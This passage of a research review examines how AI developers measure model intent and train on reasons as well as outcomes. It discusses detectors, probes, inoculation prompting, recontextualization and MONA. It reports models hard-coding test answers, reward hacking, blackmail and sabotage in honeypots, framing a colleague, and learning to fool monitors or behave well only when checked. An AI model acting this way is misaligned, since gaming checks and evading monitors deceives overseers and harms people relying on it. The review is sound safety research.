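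Treating the reward as the agent's desire conflicts with Turner's argument that agents need not want what trainers reward. It also fits badly with the CoinRun result. The agent was rewarded for getting the coin, so on this reading it wanted the coin, yet it ran past one placed in front of it. Duff suggests testing instead whether the agent would regard its action as a failure if the result did not occur. This avoids equating desire with reward, but a tester would need a way to find out what the agent regards as failure.

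### Four instruments

Developers have four main ways to collect evidence of a model's intent.

| Instrument | What it observes | What must be true for it to show intent | Added cost per training episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual test | Whether the model acts differently when an outcome is guaranteed | The model believes the change, and the change affects nothing else | Several reruns, often with a simulated environment |
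| Reading the chain of thought | The reasons the model writes before acting | Those reasons drive the action | One reading by a grader |
| Probe | A pattern in the model's internal activity | The pattern means what it meant in the labelled examples | Very little once the probe exists |
| Asking the model | The model's own account | The model can identify its reasons and reports them truthfully | One short response and a grader to read it |

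Researchers can measure the accuracy of these methods only on cases where they already know the aim, and the simplest way to get such cases is to assign one. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit until the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead. The counterfactual test correctly identified this aim, but accuracy on assigned aims may not carry over to aims that a model acquired in training, which nobody knows in advance.

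The experiment by Højmark and colleagues on o3 gave an unusually clear result among recent counterfactual tests. Changing the late checkpoint's beliefs about its grader altered its behaviour so much that a handful of runs under each belief would reveal the difference. The gap was much smaller for the earlier checkpoint, where a tester would need about 66 runs under each belief for the gap to equal two standard errors. A developer could fine-tune two copies of a few checkpoints, one for each belief, but could not do this for every episode of a training run.

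Changing the prompt takes less work than fine-tuning, but testing agents this way still takes a lot. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) points out that working out what an agent would have done requires simulating how its environment would have responded. If the disk-space agent takes a different first step, the tester needs a server that reacts to it. The number of outcome combinations to check also grows quickly. Ten possible outcomes form 1,023 combinations, and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues accept that checking them all is infeasible in practice.

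The tester must then decide whether two responses are different actions. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, note that a language model's actions are often implicit in free text, so comparing the text word by word can mislead. They compare higher-level features of the actions instead. For the disk-space agent, "I'll remove the folder" and a delete command are the same action in different words.

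Running the tests only after something goes wrong reduces the amount of testing needed. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes a retrospective analysis for deciding responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm. The analysis uses numerical measures of the system's agency and intention, so responsibility can be a matter of degree. Like any check made only after a bad result, it misses cases that turned out well only by luck.

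Reading the chain of thought needs no reruns, but it reveals intent only if the written reasons affect what the model does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested part of this by interrupting a model's reasoning at 240 points during a grid task, adding a sentence claiming that its second-choice move was correct, and making it choose at once. The researchers analysed the 201 cases in which the suggested move differed from the one the model had eventually made. The model switched to the suggested move every time when it had given its eventual move less than a 70% chance, and 62.5% of the time when it had given that move at least a 95% chance.

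Written reasoning can therefore strongly steer a model's actions, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to monitor that reasoning. But the added sentence named a move rather than a motive, so the experiment does not show that a sentence like "I want to protect the records" controls whether an agent deletes a folder. The model also did not follow the added sentence in more than a third of the cases where it was most confident. If an agent is already sure it will delete a folder before it writes down why, its explanation may have little to do with the decision.

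A probe reads a model's internal activity instead of relying on what the model says. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* describes the chance to look inside an algorithm as a huge advantage over judging a person or a company. Running a probe during training takes little extra compute because the model already computes the internal activity. Labelling the probe's training examples is difficult. A developer can instruct a model to lie and label the result as deception, but a model following that instruction may not be in the same internal state as one that deceives a user for its own ends. The probe might detect the instruction, or the topic of lying, instead of deception. A developer can reduce this risk by testing the probe on situations unlike those in its training examples, though someone must still know which of the new cases involve deception.

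Asking a model why it acted is easy, and the answer is easy to read. But Marioriyad and Rohban found with model judges that a model's account can leave out a real influence even when there is no obvious reason to conceal it. Ashton and Franklin raise a more basic objection, that simple trial-and-error agents cannot explain their actions at all without some model of the world. A developer can check some answers against the model's behavior. If the disk-space agent says it would have left the folder alone had there been enough space, the developer can rerun the task with more space and see whether it does. Some developers also train models to give honest accounts, using confessions or lie detectors.

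### Rare bad aims and false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when bad aims are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 episodes involve a bad aim, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. It flags 95 episodes correctly and 495 incorrectly, so only about 16% of the flagged episodes involve a bad aim.

| Episodes with a bad aim | False-alarm rate | Flagged episodes that are real |
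|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 68% |
| 1% | 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 1% | 49% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

Applying a second detector to the flagged episodes helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If it had the same accuracy, it would keep about 90 of the real cases and 25 of the false alarms, so 78% of the remaining flags would be real. That condition is hard to satisfy, because an odd but innocent phrase in the chain of thought could mislead a grader reading the text and also affect the model's internal activity, which a probe reads.

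False alarms matter most when someone acts on a single flag, for instance by discarding an episode or opening an investigation. They do less damage in training if they are random, because training depends on averages. An episode with a bad aim is still 19 times as likely to receive a penalty as one without, so the penalties push the model in the right direction overall.

False alarms do more harm when they are concentrated on one kind of honest behaviour. Suppose the detector flags half of the 10% of honest episodes in which the agent openly discusses the risk of losing data, and no other honest episodes. The overall false-alarm rate is still 5%. In the simple update rule described earlier, the pressure on a habit is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in average score. With a penalty of 1 for each flag, the pressure against bad aims is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.90, or about 0.009. The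 pressure against discussing the risk is about 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.045. The model would therefore face about five times as much pressure to stop mentioning risks as to stop having bad aims.

### When the reading becomes part of the score

Training on a detector's readings can also reduce the detector's accuracy. In the earlier example, 100 of every 10,000 episodes have bad aims, and the detector catches 95 of them. If penalties make the kinds it catches 20 times rarer but leave the kinds it misses as common as before, about five detectable and five undetectable episodes remain. The detector then catches only about half of the bad aims. If its false-alarm rate has not changed, fewer than 1% of the episodes it flags have bad aims.

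Training in this example removed the bad aims the detector could catch and left the others, without teaching the model any new way to hide them. This cut the number of bad aims by about 90%, which is the best argument for using such a detector in training. But a developer who still relies on the original 95% figure may take the lack of real detections as proof that almost no bad aims are left. Undetected bad aims may also become more common if they earn a higher outcome score than honest work, as Byrnes's argument implies.

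Each of these measures can become less accurate as a model learns to satisfy it. A model penalised for writing "skip the check" may stop writing it and still skip the check. A model can learn to fake a probe's reading, as one of Byrnes's commenters warned, and training on its answers to questions can teach it which answers the grader rewards. A counterfactual test is harder to pass with words alone, but a model could learn to recognise the sentences testers use to guarantee an outcome.

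As a precaution, developers can measure an instrument's accuracy again on the trained model, using new cases whose answers they know. It also helps to keep at least one instrument out of the score used in training. For example, a developer might reward what a grader finds in the chain of thought and use counterfactual tests only to check the finished model. Training could still affect the results of those tests indirectly, but it would not directly reward the model for doing well on them.

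### Whether there is a stable intent to measure

Some researchers doubt that language models have intentions to measure. Murray Shanahan has warned against applying words such as "believes" and "intends" to these systems. He and his colleagues describe a language model as role-playing, with different contexts bringing out different characters. On this view, measuring intent in one conversation describes only the character in that conversation, and another prompt could bring out a character with other aims. Training on such a measurement would then reward role-play, because the model would have no stable aim of its own to strengthen.

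The character-traits study contains some evidence for this view. Ward, Yang and colleagues began conversations with ten questions already answered, some well and some badly, and measured how the models then answered. An older OpenAI model, davinci, gave more harmful answers after harmful ones. GPT-4's harmfulness barely depended on the earlier answers, but it became less consistently truthful after false ones and began to imitate them after longer runs.

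Ward, Yang and colleagues reply that a trait is just a pattern of behaviour, and that a model has the trait to the extent that the pattern holds across many cases. If an agent still protects customer records when a tester changes the wording, the reviewer or the reward, "it intends to protect the records" is a useful summary that lets us predict what it will do. The claim doesn't require the model to have experiences or a humanlike mind. People already speak this way about companies, and courts convict companies of crimes that require intent.

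One objection is that this standard is too easy to meet. A thermostat turns off the heating when the room is already warm, so by the behavioural test it intends to warm the room. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems. They consider it more appropriate the more closely a system resembles an agent that pursues its goals rationally, and argue that GPT-4 came close enough. For training, developers need to know whether the pattern will persist in untested situations, and it may not matter much whether "intent" is strictly the correct word for it.

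Consistent behaviour in tests is good evidence of how a model will behave in similar situations. It is weaker evidence of how the model will behave on an unsupervised server, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a check will also be consistent in every test it detects. To distinguish such a model from one that behaves well regardless, a developer has to build tests that the model can't tell apart from unsupervised use, which will be harder with more capable models.

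## Training experiments in which the actions are the same and the reasons differ

Outcome rewards do not depend on an agent's reasons. To test whether this matters without measuring intent, researchers train copies of a model on examples with the same actions but different reasons, then compare how the copies behave on new tasks. The reasons may appear in the model's own reasoning, in its explanation to a user, or in the request it received. Most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning, so the model is not trained to satisfy a grader.

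### Honest programs and thoughts of cheating

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner tested whether a model can learn to cheat from examples that contain no cheating. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as a case where removing explanatory context increased reward hacking.

The experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and programming problems that each had several tests, one of them wrong. A correct program would fail the wrong test, so a program could pass them all only by treating one input as a special case, which the researchers counted as cheating. In the prompt, they told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. Under this prompt, the model cheated in 28% of its solutions.

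The researchers then sampled ten solutions per problem and kept only the honest ones. A judge model filtered out most of the cheats, and the researchers removed two or three that it had missed, leaving only 146 solutions. They trained one copy of GPT-4o-mini on these solutions with the original prompt still attached, and another copy on the same solutions with the encouragement to cheat deleted from the prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the first copy cheated less than GPT-4o-mini had before training, and the second cheated more, even though it had been trained only on honest solutions.

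The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the programs. The model mentioned the tests in its reasoning for half of the kept solutions, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. One test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the mistake, considered adding a condition to get around it, and then wrote a correct program. Such thoughts are a response to an instruction when the prompt is attached, but without it the model learns to have them unprompted, and on a later problem they may lead it to cheat.

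An outcome reward would not have detected this, because all the programs deserved full marks. Turner and Pope's view of reward would also predict this result, because imitating only the successes resembles a policy-gradient update.

Another possible cause is subliminal learning. A model's output can contain statistical traces of its prompt, which a copy of the same model may pick up even when no reader could see them. If this were the main cause, the effect should disappear in different models, so the researchers trained several on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. GPT-4o cheated more after training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated before, cheated less. But in every model, deleting the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it, so subliminal learning cannot be the whole explanation.

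GPT-4.1 may have cheated less after training because it already considered cheating on most problems. The examples would have changed its reasoning little and mainly taught it to finish with an honest program. If so, filtering for honest outcomes helps most with a model that cheats a lot and can backfire with one that cheats less.

The experiment did not include a control in which a copy of the model was trained on the programs alone, without the reasoning. If that copy still cheated more, the stated thoughts would not be the cause. The researchers agreed that this control would be valuable. They saw the same effect in a multiple-choice version of the task but did not test other kinds of problem. They did not think the effect explained why the leading models of the time cheated.

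### Declining for better reasons

Anthropic has used a similar procedure to improve behaviour by having a model write examples under a good prompt and then deleting the prompt. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional honeypots, where an agent could protect itself or its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average.

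Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model to imitate good actions. They generated scenarios similar to the tests and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not misbehave. This reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. They then created new datasets by adding instructions to the prompt, such as to oppose deception and admit uncertainty, and deleting them before training. They again kept only transcripts in which the model did not misbehave. In these responses, the model more often discussed ethics and values instead of simply ignoring the opportunity to misbehave. Training on the best of these datasets reduced the rate to about 3%.

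The amount of data does not explain the gap, since some of the comparisons gave similar results when every set had 8,000 transcripts. But the responses may have differed in more than their reasons. The most successful instruction also told the model to object openly to rules it found unjust and to leave the final decision to humans. In one response written with this instruction, the model planned to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. In a response written without it, the model also refused to commit sabotage and mentioned integrity, but said less about its obligations. The filter ensured that both kinds of response avoided the bait, but the model may have acted differently after that.

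Training on reasons also helped when the training examples looked nothing like the tests. Kutasov and colleagues built a set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to disrupt without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, explains why the decision belongs with the people who run the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Three million tokens of such conversations brought the rate down to about 1%, as did 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts.

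The result depended heavily on a data preparation step in which a second instance of Claude rewrote the first one's draft responses to fit the relevant part of the company's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting, the rate fell only from 22% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. But the rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it. A cleaner test would keep the final advice and delete only the explanation.

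The researchers turned off extended thinking, the reasoning Claude writes before it answers, for all of these datasets. The "reasons" are therefore explanations addressed to a user. These explanations are part of what the model does for the user, and a developer could value them as good conduct without claiming anything about the motive behind them.

The character the model is playing may explain the results. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude Sonnet 4 read the honeypots as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in fiction might. It misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on refusals without reasons may teach the model only what to do in one kind of story. Including the reasons gives it more information about the character who is refusing.

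Results from unfamiliar situations fit this idea. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Among the experimental models, the one trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a broader automated assessment, which Anthropic also designed.

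Kutasov and colleagues also used fiction to show reasons. They generated about 12,000 stories in which a narrator describes an AI character's thoughts as it sets boundaries or copes with criticism. Adding these stories to a set of documents about the constitution cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. They do not know whether the narrated thoughts caused this reduction, because any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have had the same effect.

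### The same insecure code, with a reason to write it

Betley and colleagues held the actions fixed more strictly in their 2025 study of emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to other, unrelated kinds. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe and retest the experiment in *Conditional misalignment*. The training examples showed an assistant giving users insecure code they had not asked for, without warning them. Models trained on these examples praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

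In the control, the assistant gave the same responses, but the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Because the code was identical, the difference must have come from the request. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request gave the assistant a reason to write the code that did not imply malice. By the same logic, training on examples of an agent deleting folders on an employee's orders should affect a model differently from training on examples of an agent deleting the same folders on its own initiative.

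The stated purpose did not remove the problem completely. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they presented the same questions as preparation for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The rate for GPT-4o was much lower, at 0.3%. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the class framing. In GPT-4.1, at least, the legitimate purpose had partly confined the bad behaviour to conversations that resembled the training data, where an ordinary safety test would miss it.

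### Inoculation prompting

Two papers from October 2025 with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, one by Tan and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, turned this effect into the technique that Redwood Research compared with its spillway motive. The developer trains a model on flawed examples with a prompt that requests the flaw, then leaves the request out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish". After training, the model often wrote in capitals but answered in English.

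For the insecure code, the training prompt was "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The finished model still wrote insecure code without the prompt, but it gave very few misaligned answers to other questions. Some broad misalignment had also come from training on harmless answers in which an assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, perhaps because the model associated odd tastes with a bad character. The same prompt reduced this misalignment too.

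A teaching purpose and an evil persona both reduced the spread of misalignment, although only the teaching purpose is a good reason to write insecure code. This complicates the idea that good reasons produce good models. The purpose and the persona each explain the insecure code, so training on it changes the model's general behavior less.

Tan and colleagues think the prompt works by making the behaviour less surprising, and the mathematics of fine-tuning gives a rough idea of how. Fine-tuning pushes up the model's internal score for a token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. If *p* is 0.1 for a token in an insecure line of code, this factor is 0.9. If a prompt asking for insecure code raises *p* to 0.9, the factor falls to 0.1, and the model has much less to learn from the example.

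Two of their tests support this explanation. In the first, a placebo prompt that closely resembled a successful one, but did not mention the flaw in the code, did not prevent misalignment. In the second, they taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, after which the prompt "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The same approach worked less well with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals.

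Wichers and colleagues applied the technique to reward hacking. They trained Qwen 2, a small open model, on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding the expected answer. When they requested such programs in the training prompts, the model learned to hack less and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four prompts they tried, it did better than before training, even though every training example was a hack. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on the language C#, worked much worse.

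Across several tasks, prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also tended to prevent it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. This fits the explanation based on surprise. Qwen 2 was an exception. None of the prompts made it hack before training, but they still worked as inoculations. They may have made hacking more likely without making it common enough to appear in samples.

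In an experiment from the same paper, a model was trained on examples in which users proposed solutions to maths problems and the model praised them and agreed. The solutions were always correct, so the model could learn to agree either because the solution was correct or because the user proposed it. Without inoculation, the model went on to confirm wrong solutions as well. Most training prompts that told it the user's solution was correct reduced this habit, but changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the prompt much less effective.

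Inoculation can also leave a model prone to misbehave under some prompts. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, it made the model more likely to misbehave when a user asked it to. Dubiński and colleagues found that innocent prompts could bring the misalignment back. After GPT-4.1 had trained on insecure code with the evil-assistant prompt, it gave misaligned answers when its instructions described it as a truth-seeking AI. The same description had no such effect on the original model. In a related experiment, even prompts that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt could trigger the unwanted behaviour.

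Dubiński and colleagues also compared training with and without written reasoning, which is similar to the control missing from the experiment on honest programs. They had the model Qwen3-32B write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that presented this as a game. They then trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on the answers, either with Qwen's reasoning or without it. When they asked unrelated questions under the training prompt, 3.1% of DeepSeek's answers were misaligned after training with the reasoning, compared with 6.3% after training without it.

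The answers were the same, so the reasoning appears to have halved the rate, perhaps because it included an explanation that the user wanted a wrong answer. But a comparable set of answers that Qwen had written without reasoning led to a rate of 18.4%, and most of the improvement over that figure occurred even when DeepSeek did not see the reasoning.

### Reward hacking in production training

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to hack coding tasks from Anthropic's production training during reinforcement learning also became misaligned on unrelated tests. They also tested inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits the hacks. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced the misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that permitting the hacks breaks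 a link, learned in pretraining, between hacking and general misalignment.

Safety training after the hacking was less effective. It removed the misalignment in ordinary conversations, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of agents. Adding the permissive prompt afterwards did not work well either. When MacDiarmid and colleagues edited finished hacking attempts so that the prompt appeared to allow hacking, and fine-tuned a model on them, the model still showed misalignment, especially when acting as an agent.

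Dubiński and colleagues suspect that inoculation works better when a model writes its own attempts under the permissive prompt. Their trivia experiments partly support this. When tested with the training prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own responses and 21.6% after training on another model's. But in a second pair of models, only one benefited much from training on its own responses.

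Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the Anthropic study at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models and found that hacking did not reliably lead to broad misalignment. In most runs, the models learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, but the effect on other behaviour varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B learned to hack this way with very little increase in misalignment. When the models instead learned about the hacks from documents, one small model framed a colleague in 65% of the relevant tests. The benefit of inoculation therefore probably depends on the model and how it is trained.

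### Recontextualization

A later paper by Azarbal and colleagues uses recontextualization, which reverses the procedure that had made GPT-4o-mini cheat. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, a model writes responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them as if the prompt had permitted misbehaviour. This teaches the model to behave well even when its instructions let it do otherwise. Wichers and colleagues report that Azarbal and colleagues used the method in reinforcement learning, and Tan and colleagues note that it can reduce specification gaming, another name for reward hacking.

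Kutasov and colleagues mention a similar effect. One of the instructions they gave the model was to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Training on well-behaved responses reduced misbehaviour more when this instruction came before them, because the instruction would normally have made the model behave worse.

| Method | Prompt while writing | Prompt while training | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
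| Deleting a prompt to cheat | Encourages cheating | Neutral | More cheating in GPT-4o-mini |
| Deleting ethical instructions | Encourages ethical conduct | Instructions removed | Less misbehaviour |
| Inoculation on existing data | Varies | Asks for the bad behaviour | Less bad behaviour without the prompt |
| Recontextualization | Discourages misbehaviour | Permits misbehaviour | Less misbehaviour |

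All four rows are consistent with the rule that the model changes most where a response differs from what the training prompt would have led it to write. Under a neutral prompt, the model would write honest programs without thinking about cheating, so training on honest programs that come with thoughts of cheating teaches it the thoughts. If the prompt is permissive and the response shows good behaviour, the model learns the behaviour. The rule is only approximate, since training on Anthropic's edited hacking attempts still caused misalignment when the prompt allowed hacking.

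Like the spillway proposal, these methods let a developer influence which reasons accompany an action without scoring the model's motives.

### Whether the stated reason was the real one

All of these experiments changed the text of the prompt or the response. They are good evidence that reasons affect how training generalises, but a reason in the text may not be the model's actual reason for acting.

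In one of GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions, the reasoning did not match the program. The model noticed that a test expected the wrong answer for the largest of three numbers, and wrote that it would comply by returning the first number in certain cases. It then wrote an ordinary program that returned the largest number. Golechha and colleagues saw the opposite mismatch in some of their runs, where a model reasoned towards a real solution and then hacked the test. A grader that rewarded stated intent would have marked down the honest program and given credit to the hack.

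Training on a reason may also fail to instil it. An update makes the words of the reasoning more likely through whatever change to the weights is easiest, and that change may not strengthen the process that first produced those words. A model could learn to write about its ethical obligations without being guided by what it writes. The Anthropic results are encouraging on this point because blackmail and sabotage became rarer in the tests. Training had therefore changed the model's behaviour as well as its wording, though not necessarily by giving it a new motive.

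Rewarding reasons in reinforcement learning carries a further risk, because the model can try different phrases until one scores well. When Kutasov and colleagues selected transcripts using the preference model that scores Claude's responses in ordinary training, the results were worse than when they checked only whether Claude had declined. They believe the preference model was bad at recognising good behaviour in these scenarios. If they had used that grader in reinforcement learning, Claude would have had many rounds to learn its mistakes.

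Kutasov and colleagues report similar benefits from using the same scenarios in reinforcement learning, if the rewards are well aligned. They also found that the gains from documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm. But they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack when its training rewards hacking.

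## Training experiments that reward reasoning, foreseeable conduct or traits

A developer can also reward good reasoning or conduct during training. Researchers have based rewards on the steps of a model's reasoning, an overseer's forecast of where each action will lead, and traits such as honesty. None of these rewards measures intent directly, but unlike an outcome reward, each could give some credit to a model that acted well and got a bad result.

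### Scoring the steps of a solution

Much of the early work used mathematics, where a grader can check each step of a solution without knowing why the model wrote it. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on final answers with feedback on steps for maths word problems. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) summarises their study as finding that training on answers alone needed fewer labels but often left the reasoning unreliable, while feedback on steps greatly reduced reasoning errors. Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained a grader on human judgements of individual steps. They used the grader to pick the best of many finished solutions and did not train the solver on its scores, so the solver could not learn to game it.

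Palandye and colleagues compared process and outcome rewards by using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The outcome reward was 1 for the right final number and 0 otherwise. They checked the answers to 1,319 problems and examined the reasoning more closely on 45.

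| Training score | Correct answers | Valid reasoning | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 56% | 79% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |

The process reward produced ten percentage points more correct answers than the outcome reward, but it does not seem to have improved the reasoning, despite the claim in the paper's abstract. In the paper's own measurements, the reasoning was valid on only 10 of the 45 problems after process training, compared with 18 after outcome training and 25 before any training. Even the share of matching steps, which process training rewarded, was lower than in the untrained model. The solutions became long, and some repeated steps. Palandye and colleagues point out that rewarding each correct step encourages a model to write too many of them.

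Giving the outcome a tenth of the weight raised the number of problems with valid reasoning to 27 of 45 and lowered accuracy by less than three points. When process got a tenth of the weight instead, accuracy was only 49.3%, worse than with the outcome reward alone. The researchers suspect that the two signals conflicted, but they give one accuracy figure for each mixture, so chance differences between training runs could also explain the low accuracy. The process reward also partly overlapped with the outcome reward, because the last calculation in a reference solution usually produces the answer.

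Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, checked reasoning more exactly. They generated word problems from networks of linked quantities, such as the number of elephants in one zoo and the total number of animals in another. A program could check whether a solution had found every quantity, linked it to the right others and given it the right value. They first trained a small model on problems that needed 2 to 10 operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14, and tested it on problems with 15 to 20.

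Adding the score for steps to the outcome reward improved the model's first-attempt success on the hardest problems by 4–5%. Putting 80% of the weight on steps gave the best balance, and the models made fewer structural errors in their reasoning. But the test counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right. This favoured the models rewarded for steps, since a model trained on outcomes alone would get no credit for a right answer with a faulty step.

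Both experiments had reference solutions to check the steps against. Most tasks have none, so a developer needs a trained grader to estimate how good each step is. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of trained graders, found that step graders are often better at choosing among finished answers than graders that score whole solutions. The advantage of step graders is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can do better and step graders may lead to severe reward hacking because their scores are noisier.

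Liu and colleagues also distinguish graders that judge whether a step is correct from those that estimate how much it contributes to reaching the right answer. The two usually agree in mathematics, but they could differ for the disk-space agent, because reading a backup log is a sound step that contributes little if the log is often wrong. Only a grader that estimates contribution would learn from results how little reading the log helps.

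### Requiring good reasoning and a good result

Developers can make step scores harder to game by attaching a condition to them. Zhang and colleagues also tested a strict rule that gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and the program has verified all of the reasoning, and 0 otherwise. This rule improved results more than the mixtures did. A developer could also reverse the condition by rewarding the answer as usual and adding a bonus for good reasoning only when the answer is right.

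The table compares these rules with an outcome reward and with the mixture that gave steps 80% of the weight, assuming a bonus of 0.5 and no step reward for faulty reasoning.

| Reasoning and result | Outcome only | Right answer counts only with verified reasoning | Reasoning counts only with a right answer | 80% process, 20% outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, right | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Sound, wrong (a sincere failure) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
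| Faulty, right (a lucky success) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Faulty, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both conditional rules give no reward for an honest attempt that fails. This makes them harder to game, because a model cannot earn credit for good reasoning alone, but it also withholds the credit that supporters of rewarding intent want to give. This rarely mattered in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because the final answer was among the quantities the program checked, so a solution with every step right almost always had the right answer too. But an agent working on real servers can do everything right and still lose records.

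The strict rule keeps more of the benefit than it appears to in the table. The harm rates used earlier were 2% for careful conduct and 10% for careless conduct, and the grader credits 90% of careful attempts and 30% of careless ones. Under the strict rule, careful conduct therefore earns an average of 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.88, and careless conduct earns 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The gap is 0.61, compared with 0.60 under a pure score for care and 0.08 under a pure outcome reward. Sincere failures are so rare in this example that refusing to reward them barely changes the average rewards the model learns from.

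They become common when the task itself is faulty, as when a programming test contains an error. The strict rule then gives 0 to the honest programs. If the grader also catches the cheating ones, they get 0 too, and the model learns nothing from the task. That is better than learning to cheat, but the developer gets no use out of the honest attempts.

Reversing the condition offers much weaker protection when an agent's accidents are rare. Suppose the agent skips the check and writes a convincing account of its care. On a hard maths problem, empty reasoning would seldom come with a right answer, so it would seldom earn the bonus. But careless deletion does no harm in 90% of attempts, and the agent would collect the bonus in all of those. At a harm rate of 0.1%, it would collect the bonus 99.9% of the time. The rule would therefore do little to discourage agents from faking care, and it would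 deny the bonus to an agent that took real care but still caused harm.

### Scoring what an overseer expects

An overseer can judge an action by its foreseeable consequences before anyone knows the real ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method at Google DeepMind around this idea. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learns to choose each action for the sake of all the reward that follows:

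ordinary score for an action = reward now + expected later rewards

Under MONA, later rewards have no effect on earlier actions. An overseer's approval takes their place:

MONA score for an action = reward now + overseer's approval

The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be for the rest of the task. It may come from a person, a formula or another model, and the developer can put a lot of effort into it, even running a prediction market or a research project. But it must not depend on what happened after the action.

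Under MONA, an overseer would score the disk-space agent's decision to open the log, then its request for permission, and then the deletion. The loss of the records could affect only the immediate reward for the deletion, whereas ordinary training would also lower the scores for the two earlier steps. If the developer scored the deletion by approval alone, the agent would earn full credit for its sincere failure. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for a different purpose, which was to stop models from using early actions to set up a cheat that earns reward later, even when nobody can recognise the cheat.

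They showed this with a two-step programming task. The model, based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote tests for a problem described in words, and a grader scored whether the tests were correct. The model then wrote a program and earned reward if the program passed those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests because its programs could pass them more easily. It got high training scores, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA produced better programs despite lower training scores. The researchers ran each method ten times.

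The same contrast appeared in two other settings. In one, a model reviewed loan applications under a monitor meant to stop it from relying on the applicant's nationality. In the other, a simple agent moved blocks around a grid and could interfere with the sensor that determined its reward. In both, ordinary training led to cheating over several steps and MONA did not. All three settings were built to contain such a cheat, so the results show that the method can work but not how often it is needed in real training.

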